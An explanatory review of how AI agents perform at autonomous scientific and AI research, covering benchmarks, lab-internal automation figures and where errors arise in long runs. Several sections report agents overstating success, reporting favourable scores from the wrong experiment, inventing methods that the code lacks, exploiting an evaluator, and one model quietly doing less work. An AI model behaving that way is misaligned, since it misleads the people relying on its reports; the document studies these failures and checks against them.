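Longer runs did not produce better papers. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically ran for 19.5 hours and GPT-6 Astra for 1.3. When Welleck's team compared different agents on the same problem, the slower agent usually met fewer conditions, but across runs by the same agent they found almost no relationship between running time and quality. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reached the same conclusion about integrity after controlling for both the agent and the task. The slow agents were also weak, but their long running times do not seem to have caused their errors.

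Extra time may still help. Each agent decided when to stop, and it may have worked longest when it was struggling, which would hide any benefit from the extra hours. In The AI Scientist's test of computing budgets, the researchers set the budget, and more computing improved the scores. The two findings are compatible if more experiments help but agents are bad at judging when they need them. GPT-6 Astra stopped after little more than an hour on problems that scientists considered worth a paper, so it could probably have used much more time.

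### Problems with a published answer

Research is easier to grade when someone has already done it. *ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, takes its 40 tasks from published papers in ten fields. The agent gets the research question, the raw data and related literature, but not the paper itself. GPT-5.1 then scores the agent's report against criteria that experts drew from the paper. A score of 50 means the report matches the paper, and a higher score means it goes further.

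The best of seven agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 21.5. Taking the highest score from any agent on each task raises the average only to about 25, so the agents tended to struggle with the same problems. Claude Code averaged 32.3 in physics but 5.5 in neuroscience.

The agents rarely failed to produce a report, but the reports looked better than they were. All seven agents scored above 70 out of 100 for professionalism and below 50 for comprehensiveness. Across the 280 runs, the most common faults were an experiment that differed from the paper's, figures or numbers that did not match the key evidence, and a missing central finding.

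A physics task about quantum computers is typical. Agents had to determine how closely the output of random circuits matched the ideal. An agent called OpenClaw correctly found that the match got worse as the circuits got longer. But the original researchers had also confirmed the result with several other measures and explained it with a model of errors in individual operations. OpenClaw did only some of those checks and left out the model. Its score of 27.45 was the highest of the seven agents on this task.

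*TruthInsightBench* (2026) points out that such benchmarks still grade agents against a target from the source paper. An agent can therefore lose points for reaching a sound conclusion by another route, which might explain some of the experiments counted as mismatches. The models were also from early 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher. *Into the Unknown* has no published answer to imitate, and it tested newer models. Its agents also did poorly, so the low scores on ResearchClawBench probably aren't just the result of penalizing agents for taking a different route.

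### Why the same agent can win in REE and fail here

Claude Opus 5.5 beat the established expert solution on 86% of the problems in REE, the benchmark in which agents improve a working program, but none of its 15 papers in *Into the Unknown* met all the conditions. The model was the same in both, so the difference must come from the tasks and the grading.

REE's agents work toward a stated measure of success and are judged only on their final score. They don't have to explain why a method works or describe their experiments accurately.

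*Into the Unknown* also gives its agents code and data to start from, but about half of its problems have no single number to improve. For example, to find out where a physical theory stops making correct predictions, an agent has to decide which cases to simulate, what counts as a failure, and when it has tested enough. It then has to write an accurate account of all this. Without a score to measure its progress, the agent has to rely on its own checks, which were lenient in most of the runs that Welleck's team read.

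The two benchmarks also score partial success differently. An agent could find a better method, which would count as a win in REE, and still fail the integrity check because its paper claimed ten repetitions when it had run nine. Opus 5.5 scored zero in *Into the Unknown* despite meeting 80% of the research conditions, so its score does not reflect a good deal of competent work.

Some of the scientists' problems have a clear measure, such as how quickly a method reconstructs a function. Grading work on those problems by that measure alone would help separate failures of research from failures of reporting. If Opus 5.5 did as well on them as it does in REE, its main weakness would be reporting, which seems easier to fix.

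### When agents choose the question

In all these tests, people chose the question or a fairly narrow topic. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave agents only a broad area, the use of a recent technology on a problem in society, and let them find their own question. Unlike the workshop test of The AI Scientist, the study reports every run.

GPT-6.1 Sol did the research. It had to list at least six recent technologies and work out what each had newly made possible. It then looked for fields where these new abilities would let someone make a decision they could not make before. It wrote at least a dozen questions from these, in addition to the first three that had come to mind. It discarded questions that could not be checked against public data, that others had already studied, or whose answers followed from the definitions. GPT-6 Astra criticised the five best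 candidates, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose among them. After the first draft, Claude Opus 5.5 reran the analysis and reviewed the paper, and GPT-6.1 Sol revised it.

All five runs produced a complete paper. Each draft took 6.5 to 11.7 hours and was then reviewed and revised. The calculations ran on a laptop. Nobody gave the agent research advice. After the initial instructions, it received only the other models' critique and review, and standard messages to resume after an interruption.

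| Question the agent chose | Answer in the final paper |
|---|---|
| Do certain corrections to satellite data help to detect a year's change in tree cover? | Not consistently |
| How much do heat forecasts for single places reveal about the chance of several being hot at once? | Little, but one additional statistic helps |
| Does returning to the same sites give a better estimate of change in Swiss crop diversity? | Yes, but simply predicting no change does better still |
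| Does satellite data help a map to recover small wetlands? | Yes in the planned test, but the gain did not carry over reliably to other areas |
| Does satellite data help to match wetlands with similar water patterns? | The study could not establish any benefit |

The last of these papers benefited most from the review. The agent had planned a control in which it scrambled the satellite data, and the scrambled data helped about as much as the real data. The agent had written a rule for this situation before seeing any results, but its draft presented the improvement in the abstract without applying the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 pointed this out, and the agent changed its main conclusion. Across the five drafts, the reviewer reproduced the reported numbers and made 40 criticisms, all of which the agent accepted at least in part.

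This is a better record of checking than most papers in *Into the Unknown* had, and a reviewer with access to the files may be one reason. But the agent could also choose questions it expected to be able to answer, whereas the scientists' problems were fixed. Fujimura did not run the system without the reviewer, so we can't tell how much the review contributed.

Two other AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, assessed the final papers. Gemini rated all five good enough for a workshop, with an average score of 5.4 out of 10, while Muse rated most of them borderline, with an average of 4.1. Both rated correctness fairly high and novelty lower, with novelty scores of 3.0 out of 5 from Gemini and 2.2 from Muse. No human experts have assessed the papers yet, and AI models can be generous reviewers, as The AI Scientist's reviewer was.

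Fujimura also departed from the registered plan, which was to run the system five more times after a pilot. When three of those results were already known, Fujimura counted the pilot as one of the five and cancelled the last run. This didn't hide a failed run, but it left only five runs, including the pilot.

The runs were more autonomous than those behind The AI Scientist's workshop papers, because no person chose among the ideas or drafts. The agents wrote 77 candidate questions in nine fields, from health to cultural heritage, but four of the five final papers used the same kind of satellite data. The rules encouraged this narrow focus, since few recent technologies come with both public outputs and public data to check those outputs against.

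The person who writes the instructions also has a lot of influence over what the agent studies, because a few lines set the broad area. In earlier runs, when the instructions specified computer science, the same model chose topics such as caches and document retrieval. In one of those runs, 7 of 15 candidates were about saving storage or working within similar limits, apparently because the instructions had limited the agent's own storage. After Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence about societal problems, 14 of 15 candidates concerned such problems. Other parts of the instructions had changed too, so this was not a controlled experiment.

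Gemini and Muse judged in 19 of their 20 reviews that a reader could have partly predicted the main answer from the study's design. Fujimura considers this the system's weakest point. The agents could carry out a study and correct it after criticism, but they had trouble finding a question whose answer was both important and uncertain.

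## How much AI research do agents do inside the laboratories?

Fujimura's agents ran small studies on a laptop, but the companies that build the models give agents far more computing power and use them in research for the next model. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were finishing nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help, and Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code. How much this speeds up the research is less clear. An outside assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier rate, while Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress.

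Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic argues that it has to, because public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. That seems right, but it leaves outsiders dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts it in *When AI Builds AI*.

### OpenAI's research intern

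In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The definition doesn't include a success rate, so an agent that completed a three-day task one time in ten would arguably meet it. Such an intern is evidence that agents can finish tasks people give them, but not that they can run a project.

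OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. At eight hours per workday, that is about 25 hours of running time, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked. By October it had reached 5.7 workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

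OpenAI's August figure measures how long agents ran, not how much research they produced. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding a better way to train a model. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, inaccurately described the figure as "more than three days of research output" per human day.

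Other measures of use have the same weakness. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. That researcher surely didn't get 50 times as much done. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's daily agent use was worth just over $600 in mid-August and $2,400 in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that such increases partly reflect a move to more expensive models and changes in how the models and harnesses behave.

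Changes in what people do are more convincing evidence. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Agents seem to have replaced much of this help from colleagues.

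### How often agents succeed without help

To estimate success rates for the September report, OpenAI took a random 2% of conversations from January to July. An AI agent estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the working agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose over the period, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

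In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed with estimates of how often agents succeeded with no human intervention at all.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, describes the latter result as a 75% failure rate, which is too harsh because the 75% includes tasks that agents completed with human help. Some people may also have stepped in when the agent would have succeeded alone.

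These rates imply much shorter time horizons than METR's tests do. Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to the two October rates gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. The same curve gives about a one-in-six chance of finishing a 24-hour task (three working days) without help. An intern that can do "a few days" of work would therefore usually need some help with it.

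The March rates give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, so the horizon more than doubled in seven months. The 80% horizon rose much less, from about 13 minutes to 16. Both 80% figures are rough because they come from extending the curve well below two hours, but Naam's comparison with METR-style forecasts implies a similar figure for OpenAI in September, about 12 minutes, and about 9 minutes for Google. If these estimates are right, agents have become much more useful for long tasks that a researcher is willing to check or repeat, but hardly more reliable.

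### What else could have raised the rates

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed the kinds of tasks they gave the agents. Such a change could raise the overall success rate a lot even if the agents didn't improve. Suppose agents always succeed on 80% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 5% of the tasks in March to 43% in October, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%.

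Monitoring grew between January and August, but so did every other category of research work. OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, since one three-hour task can be much harder for an agent than another. OpenAI could separate improvements in the agents from improvements in delegation by giving the March and October models the same set of past tasks.

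More computing power may also have helped, since an agent with a larger budget can test more versions of a program before it stops, and spending on agents rose steeply over these months. Similarly, OpenAI's count of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's available computing power had grown significantly since 2025, so researchers could have run more experiments even without agents.

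The classifier can also introduce errors, because it has to judge from the records whether a task succeeded, and a broken program is easier to recognise than a misleading analysis. Leaving out uncertain cases makes the remaining verdicts more reliable but probably also removes much of the open-ended work that agents find hardest. The rates are therefore better evidence about tasks with a clear outcome than about research as a whole.

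### Who has the ideas?

OpenAI sorted its agents' work using Epoch AI's scheme, which divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and has grown since. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens agents produced.

Token counts are a poor measure of agents' influence on planning, because a decision that commits a month of computing may take one sentence, while the program that carries it out takes thousands of lines. OpenAI's interviews give better evidence. According to The Rundown AI, researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra discussed in the interviews came from people.

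For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said that Codex had helped to generate key insights about pre-training. This is some of the most direct evidence that agents contribute ideas as well as labour to AI research, but it is weak evidence of autonomy. "Helped" could mean that an agent proposed the central idea or that it made a graph in which a researcher noticed something. A record of who first suggested each change, and what people had told the agent by then, would show which. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

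### What Anthropic means when Claude "leads"

Anthropic's main measure covers all of its AI research and development, including work that nobody gives to an agent. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things the public should be able to track: the share of research done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how companies allocate their computing power.

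Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested it and asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair. If the engineer had found the fault and told Claude which lines to change, Claude would not have led the task, even though it wrote the code.

Anthropic weights the tasks by how long they would take a person, so one eight-hour task counts as much as 16 half-hour tasks. This keeps a large number of trivial jobs from inflating the figure. But the ratings come partly from Claude, which may overstate how much of the work it did. Any such error could change between versions of the model, so it could affect the trend as well as the level.

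The 26% and OpenAI's 46% are shares of different things. If researchers delegated half of their work and agents finished half of that alone, the agents' success rate would be 50%, but they would have done only a quarter of all the work. A company could also raise the success rate by delegating fewer, easier tasks, but agents would then lead a smaller share of the work.

Anthropic's best-known figure is a still narrower measure, the share of the company's code that Claude writes. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports from a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions that month. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. The Decoder had already reported a share above 90% by July.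 A share that high has little room to rise, so it won't show much about further progress.

### Why more code need not mean faster discovery

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. Six are spent writing programs and analysing results, and four are spent deciding what to try, waiting for training runs and discussing what the results mean. If agents make the programming and analysis ten times faster, the six weeks shrink to 0.6, the other four stay the same, and the project takes 4.6 weeks. The team finishes projects only about 2.2 times as fast, even though it may produce code ten times as fast while it is coding.

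In general, if agents make a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

With *s* = 0.6 and *k* = 10, the factor is 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. Even if agents did their part instantly, it would be only 2.5. After the tenfold improvement, the four slow weeks make up 87% of the project, so a quicker decision would help much more than a better coding agent. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort.

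Applied to Anthropic's 26%, the formula gives a speedup of 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times, if the tasks that Claude led had taken no human time and nothing else had changed. The true effect on people's speed could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead.

The calculation assumes that the project stays the same, but researchers with fast agents may choose different projects, or try five versions of an idea where they used to try one. Some of this extra work is valuable, but much of the extra code may not be. In a July note, a researcher at METR (2026) suggests that agents may make people more than 20 times as fast at writing low-stakes code that nobody would have bothered to write before, and that this code is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. An engineer who adds 20 units of such code to every unit of normal code produces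 21 times as much code but only two to five times as much value. AI-written code may also be longer than human code that does the same thing.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published a similar argument in October 2025, guessing that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive. *My picture of the present in AI* later estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was sped up about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. Agents have improved since then. In OpenAI's November report, the median of 101 people surveyed said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but if a team's output is proportional to its headcount, the trade would be worthwhile only if agents made the remaining people at least 1.67 times as productive.

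### How much faster researchers affect the pace of progress

AI research needs computing power as well as people's time, so a team that writes its experiments twice as fast may just wait longer for chips. Some evidence comes from OpenAI, which in August restricted work on its Astra models to more secure environments. The chips allocated to those models for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other experiments they wanted to run. In the survey, respondents would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents but only 30% of its computing power, which suggests they find computing power harder to replace.

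Researchers disagree about how much faster people would have to work to double the overall pace of progress. The METR note guesses about 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about 5 times and puts the figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at around 8. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the improvement it had observed, which Redwood takes to mean about 40 times and considers far too high.

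One simple way to compare these guesses is to assume that the overall pace grows as a fixed power of people's speed. The last column shows how doubling that speed would change the overall pace.

| Estimate | Speed-up of people's work needed to double progress | Gain in progress if people work twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| METR researcher | 3.5 times | 47% |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 35% |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood understands it | 8 times | 26% |
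| Anthropic, as Redwood reads it | 40 times | 14% |

Redwood's objection to the last row is persuasive. People who could do a year's work in nine days would surely find ways to use their chips much better, for example by testing ideas on smaller models or catching faulty runs early. But none of the four figures is a measurement, and the sources don't all define people's speed the same way. A company could therefore report a large gain in its researchers' productivity while its pace of progress changes only modestly.

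### Has progress sped up?

In November, METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

The acceleration is better established than its cause. Nobody can rerun the year at Anthropic without Claude, and the company was also growing quickly, so additional staff and chips may have contributed. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't judge the explanation. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. The result also covers only clearly defined tasks, and a model's score on these may rise faster than its ability to do vaguer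 work.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

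The simpler explanation for the steady index is that agents had saved people time without yet changing the overall pace of research. Agents might instead have kept progress from slowing as each improvement became harder to find than the last. That argument could explain almost any result, though, and it would need evidence that Google's research had become harder.

Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu was more optimistic in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both statements could be true if the effect is very recent, or if agents have shortened the time between releases without making capabilities rise faster over the year.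 The October finding deserves more weight for now because it is based on a capability index and a count of code changes, while the interview gives one executive's judgment. The next few readings of the index should show whether Kavukcuoglu is right.

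## Where in a long run do errors arise, and do checks catch them?

Researchers have found frequent errors at every stage of a long run. Models approve most weak proposals, agents report success on claims they haven't established, and papers give real numbers for the wrong experiments. Agents correct themselves fairly well when they have a clear measure to check against, but much less well when they must judge their own work.

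### Judging an idea before testing it

A flawed experiment is easiest to fix before anyone runs it. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can spot such flaws at that stage. It drew on 35,209 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations, selecting papers whose reviewers largely agreed about the soundness of the methods. A model then removed the results, leaving only the hypothesis and the planned experiments. This gave 1,099 proposals, of which the reviewers had rated 641 sound and 458 weak. Twelve models judged whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis.

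On average, the models approved 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the weak ones. If 20% of proposals were sound, only 24% of those approved at these rates would be sound.

Ho and colleagues also told the models to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong. The models then approved only 20% of the weak proposals, but also only 36% of the sound ones. The effect varied by model. GPT-5.4, the best model with ordinary instructions, rejected everything, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved, approving 66% of the sound proposals and 28% of the weak ones.

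The reviewers had seen each paper's results, which may have influenced their ratings. To check this, 12 machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged weak.

The published percentages imply that the researchers approved roughly 8% of the proposals that the conference reviewers had rated weak and 58% of those rated sound. GPT-5.4 approved 27% of the first group and 56% of the second. The researchers were clearly better at rejecting weak proposals, though only one researcher judged each one, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

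Models do notice blatant flaws. When the team gave 100 sound proposals experiments that badly mismatched their hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But models often miss subtler flaws. Even an agent that searched the literature approved 66% of the weak proposals at the strictest threshold the team reported.

### Turning a plan into results

A sound plan can still fail in the experiments. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed nine systems through a project based on a published study about decoding movement from brain recordings, even when the electrodes pick up different neurons from one session to the next. Each system received the problem, the core idea, the data, one graphics chip and up to 72 hours to go through seven stages, from literature review to finished paper.

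The team chose ten claims in advance and set a criterion for success for each. For the main claim, the new decoder had to beat every baseline on all three subjects. Each system ran twice. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra judged the work.

The systems averaged 60.9 out of 100 for design and planning, 42.2 for carrying out the experiments, and 45.7 for analysis and writing. Each score uses different criteria, so the 19-point gap doesn't prove that experiments are harder than planning. The verdicts on the claims are easier to interpret. In the first run, the nine systems together met 14 of 90 criteria according to Claude Opus 5 and 5 according to GPT-6 Astra.

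The systems' own reports were much more optimistic. GPT-5.6 Sol reported success on eight of its ten claims, but Claude Opus 5 confirmed only three. Sol had established those three within 16 minutes. Between 46 and 91 minutes into the experiments, its reported total rose from three to eight while the confirmed total stayed at three. GPT-6 Astra also reported eight successes, of which four held up.

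More attempts didn't help much. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the main claim six times and raised its accuracy on one subject from 0.49 to 0.54 (where 1 is perfect), but never met the criterion.

Some of the problems began earlier in the run. Jiang and colleagues retested three of the systems, starting each stage from the published study's version of the earlier work instead of the system's own, and scores for the experiments rose by 19 to 31 points. Some of the gain may have come from starting each stage in a fresh workspace, but the systems' own plans had evidently lowered their scores.

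Software designed for research didn't raise the score. GPT-5.5 scored 45.0 overall in Codex, and 43.0 and 39.2 when the team added two different collections of research skills. AutoResearchClaw, a dedicated research pipeline using the same model, scored 21.4. One of its runs failed because of a missing software import and the other because of a misidentified dataset.

These results come mainly from one study, and the criteria may undervalue valid approaches that differ from the original. The systems did better on a second study but still met only 25 of 88 criteria.

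### Stages that work alone can fail together

Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, looked more closely at how a whole run fails. They used experiments in which scientists switch on particular neurons in fruit flies with light and film the flies walking. The pipeline's seven stages track the flies, align the tracks, locate points on each body, calculate features of the movement, identify walking, separate each leg's steps, and test whether the light changed how long the feet stay on the ground.

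The team tested four combinations of harness and model, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and gave each combination three attempts at each stage. When the agents received one stage at a time, they nearly always succeeded at calculating features and identifying walking. Some of their solutions for locating body points matched or beat the scientists' own. But all 12 attempts at tracking the flies failed, and only one combination ever separated the steps correctly. With correct inputs, agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reliably completed the final statistical test.

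None of the 12 attempts at the whole pipeline got the final test right. In six of them, the agents had full instructions for every stage, so they didn't have to divide up the job themselves. Accumulated errors explain only part of this failure, because the agents also did worse on stages that the team graded independently of the earlier ones. In the six runs with full instructions, nearly half of the trained models for two of the stages didn't follow the required format, so the team couldn't evaluate them. Claude Code also trained its networks for less time than it did when given a single stage.

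To locate the errors, Horstmann and colleagues replaced the agents' fly tracks with correct ones and reran the rest of the pipeline. The final test still failed every time, so better tracking alone would not have been enough. When they corrected all of the final test's inputs, it succeeded in three of six cases.

Because of their errors, the agents also missed real effects, detecting only one of the 48 they should have found across the 12 runs. A reader would have concluded that switching on these neurons did almost nothing.

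### Misreading one's own plots

The agents had no correct answers to check their fly tracking against, so they judged their own output as a scientist would, by looking at images of the results. Horstmann and colleagues read the records of these inspections and found that agents sometimes caught a real problem and fixed it. In other cases, the agents looked at an image that lacked the information they needed, missed a visible problem, or noticed the problem and dismissed it as harmless. These failures outnumbered the successful repairs on every task in which agents looked at images. In one final submission, the marks for the flies were all off target, and many other marks had no fly near them.

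Further work often made the tracking worse. Of eight attempts that produced more than one version, the final version was worse than the agent's best in six and worse than its first in four.

Locating body points went much better. The agents had labelled examples for this task, so they could calculate an error score for each version. All 11 attempts that produced more than one version improved on their first, and in nine of them the last version was the best. The contrast suggests that the agents could improve a program when they had a reliable score, though tracking may also be harder in other ways.

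Some errors had simpler causes. Four times, an agent stopped a training run because it mistook total processor time for elapsed time, and so believed the program had been running 13 to 42 times longer than it had. A harness could prevent this by displaying the elapsed time. Misreading an image is harder to fix, though the newer models that have replaced these two may do it less often. While preparing the tasks, the team also found bugs in the scientists' own software that had gone unnoticed in peer review.

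### A real number from the wrong experiment

An agent can run an experiment correctly and then report the wrong result. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, found a clear example when they audited papers by several systems at Google. They had given The AI Scientist a problem called Prism, which is to distribute language models among graphics chips. A higher score is better. The error arose as follows:

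1. The system's search selected a program that scored 22.79.
2. The system also tested variants with parts of the method removed, to find out which parts mattered. One variant, which lacked a particular way of choosing the starting arrangement, scored 25.39.
3. The system saved that score in a summary of the variants.
4. The model that wrote the paper received summaries from every stage. It reported 25.39 as the result for the selected program.

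The best human solution scored 21.89, so the error made a 4% improvement look like 16%.

A simple search for fabricated values would miss this error because 25.39 appears in the system's own summary. To catch it, someone has to check which program produced the number. Running the selected program again gives 22.79.

Meng and colleagues found the same kind of error in four of the system's papers and describe it as picking the most favourable score. But in one of the four, the wrong number was lower than the right one, so some of these errors may be ordinary mix-ups.

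Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how common such errors are in papers from *Into the Unknown*, most of which had failed an integrity check. They examined 211 reported results by hand and found no proper support for 53. Of these, 47 were real values from the wrong source, and only 6 had no source in the files. One paper reported the baseline's score as that of its new method. Another reported that a technique multiplied a cost by 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the time a step took, in seconds.

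The team checked each reported value by searching the run's files for it, and this check accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported results. A long run produces so many numbers that almost any value will match one of them. When the team slightly altered reported numbers, for example changing 0.4583 to 0.4590, about 88% of the altered values also appeared somewhere in the files.

The team's checker compares the words around a number with the label on the stored value. For example, a sentence giving a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits matches a stored value of 0.87487 labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". The checker then tries nearby wrong values and accepts the original number only if it fits better than all of them.

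| Check | Supported results accepted (of 158) | Unsupported results accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere | 158 | 50 |
| Check the label and nearby values | 78 | 7 |

The stricter check rejected about half of the supported results, so its rejections are not evidence that a number is false. Claude Opus 5.5, given the passages and the best matches, accepted 95% of the supported results but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. The two worked better together. Among results that the team had not used to tune any method, both accepted 52, of which 51 were properly supported, so people could concentrate on the results that either one rejected.

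Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that most of these errors would disappear if software inserted numbers directly from the result files instead of having the model retype them. This would prevent copying mistakes, but it would have prevented the Prism error only if the software also made sure that the number came from the selected program.

Tracing numbers also can't show whether a model skipped work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models sometimes did less work on certain tasks without saying so.

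### Tying each claim to its evidence

Google's answer is to record the evidence while the system does the research. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes this system, which the earlier paper calls ScientistOne. It takes every reference from a database of academic papers rather than from the model's memory. Each factual statement in the draft has a tag pointing to its source, such as a line in an experiment log. A separate step checks the statements against their sources, and the system rewrites any that overstate the evidence.

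Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with four other systems, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each wrote 15 papers on five computing problems. The audit reran the programs, looked for any that broke the task's rules, searched for every reference, and compared each paper's description of its method with the code. It left out the scores for one problem because they depend on the hardware.

| System | Scores reproduced | Papers whose programs broke the rules | References that don't exist | Papers whose method matches the code |
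|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| The AI Scientist | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |

Google designed both the winning system and the audit, and it had to adapt the other systems to these problems. The AI Scientist was such a poor fit for the problems that Meng and colleagues advise against comparing its results on rules and methods with the others'. Still, many of the differences between systems have clear causes. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher let the model write references from memory. In AutoResearchClaw, the model that wrote the paper had no information about how the program worked, so it made up a method.

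ScientistOne still makes errors, including some that the table doesn't show:

- **Invented methods.** One paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the program was a simple routing method that used no language model. Meng and Pfister's announcement gives the same phrase as an example of what other systems got wrong.
- **Exploits.** One ScientistOne program raised its score by rearranging data in a way that the evaluator failed to notice. Only one of five AI judges objected, so the audit counted no violation.
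- **Misused references.** The audit confirms that a cited paper exists, but it doesn't check whether the paper supports the statement.
- **Misattributed numbers.** In ScientistOne's papers, 627 of 639 numbers matched the log line in their tag to within 5%. This check compares only the values, so a number tagged to the wrong experiment could still pass.
- **Exaggeration.** The checks can miss vague praise such as "near-optimal". An AI reviewer accepted 6 of ScientistOne's 15 papers, compared with 2 for the best of the others, and often complained of missing comparisons with published methods.

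### Repairing a weak link during the run

*EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to catch errors before they spread. It records how each problem leads to a gap in existing research, then to a hypothesis, an experiment, a finding and a claim. A model inspects the links. When it finds a weak one, the system redoes that step and everything that depends on it. If the repair makes things worse, the system goes back to an earlier version.

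In one EviGraph run, the research gap concerned needlessly complicated text classifiers, but the hypothesis was about how a model distributes its attention. The experiment ran without an error, so an ordinary pipeline could have gone on to write the paper. EviGraph's inspector detected the mismatch, and the system replaced the hypothesis, experiment, finding and claim.

Ren and colleagues compared EviGraph with two other systems using the same model.

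| System | Claims traceable to the research | Numbers that match the records |
|---|---|---|
| EviGraph | 37.9% | 87.7% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 27.0% | 53.0% |
| NanoResearch | 14.4% | 96.2% |

The team's reported 40% gain in traceable claims is relative; the share rose by 11 percentage points. About one number in eight still doesn't match the records, compared with one in 26 for NanoResearch.

Only 38% of the claims are traceable, even though EviGraph is supposed to finish a paper only once every claim has a valid chain of evidence. This is partly because the model extracting the claims also picked up broad statements that are hard to trace. The inspector may also be too lenient, as models were with weak proposals in *SoundnessBench*. Ren and colleagues didn't test the parts of the system separately, so it is unclear how much the inspections contributed to the gain.

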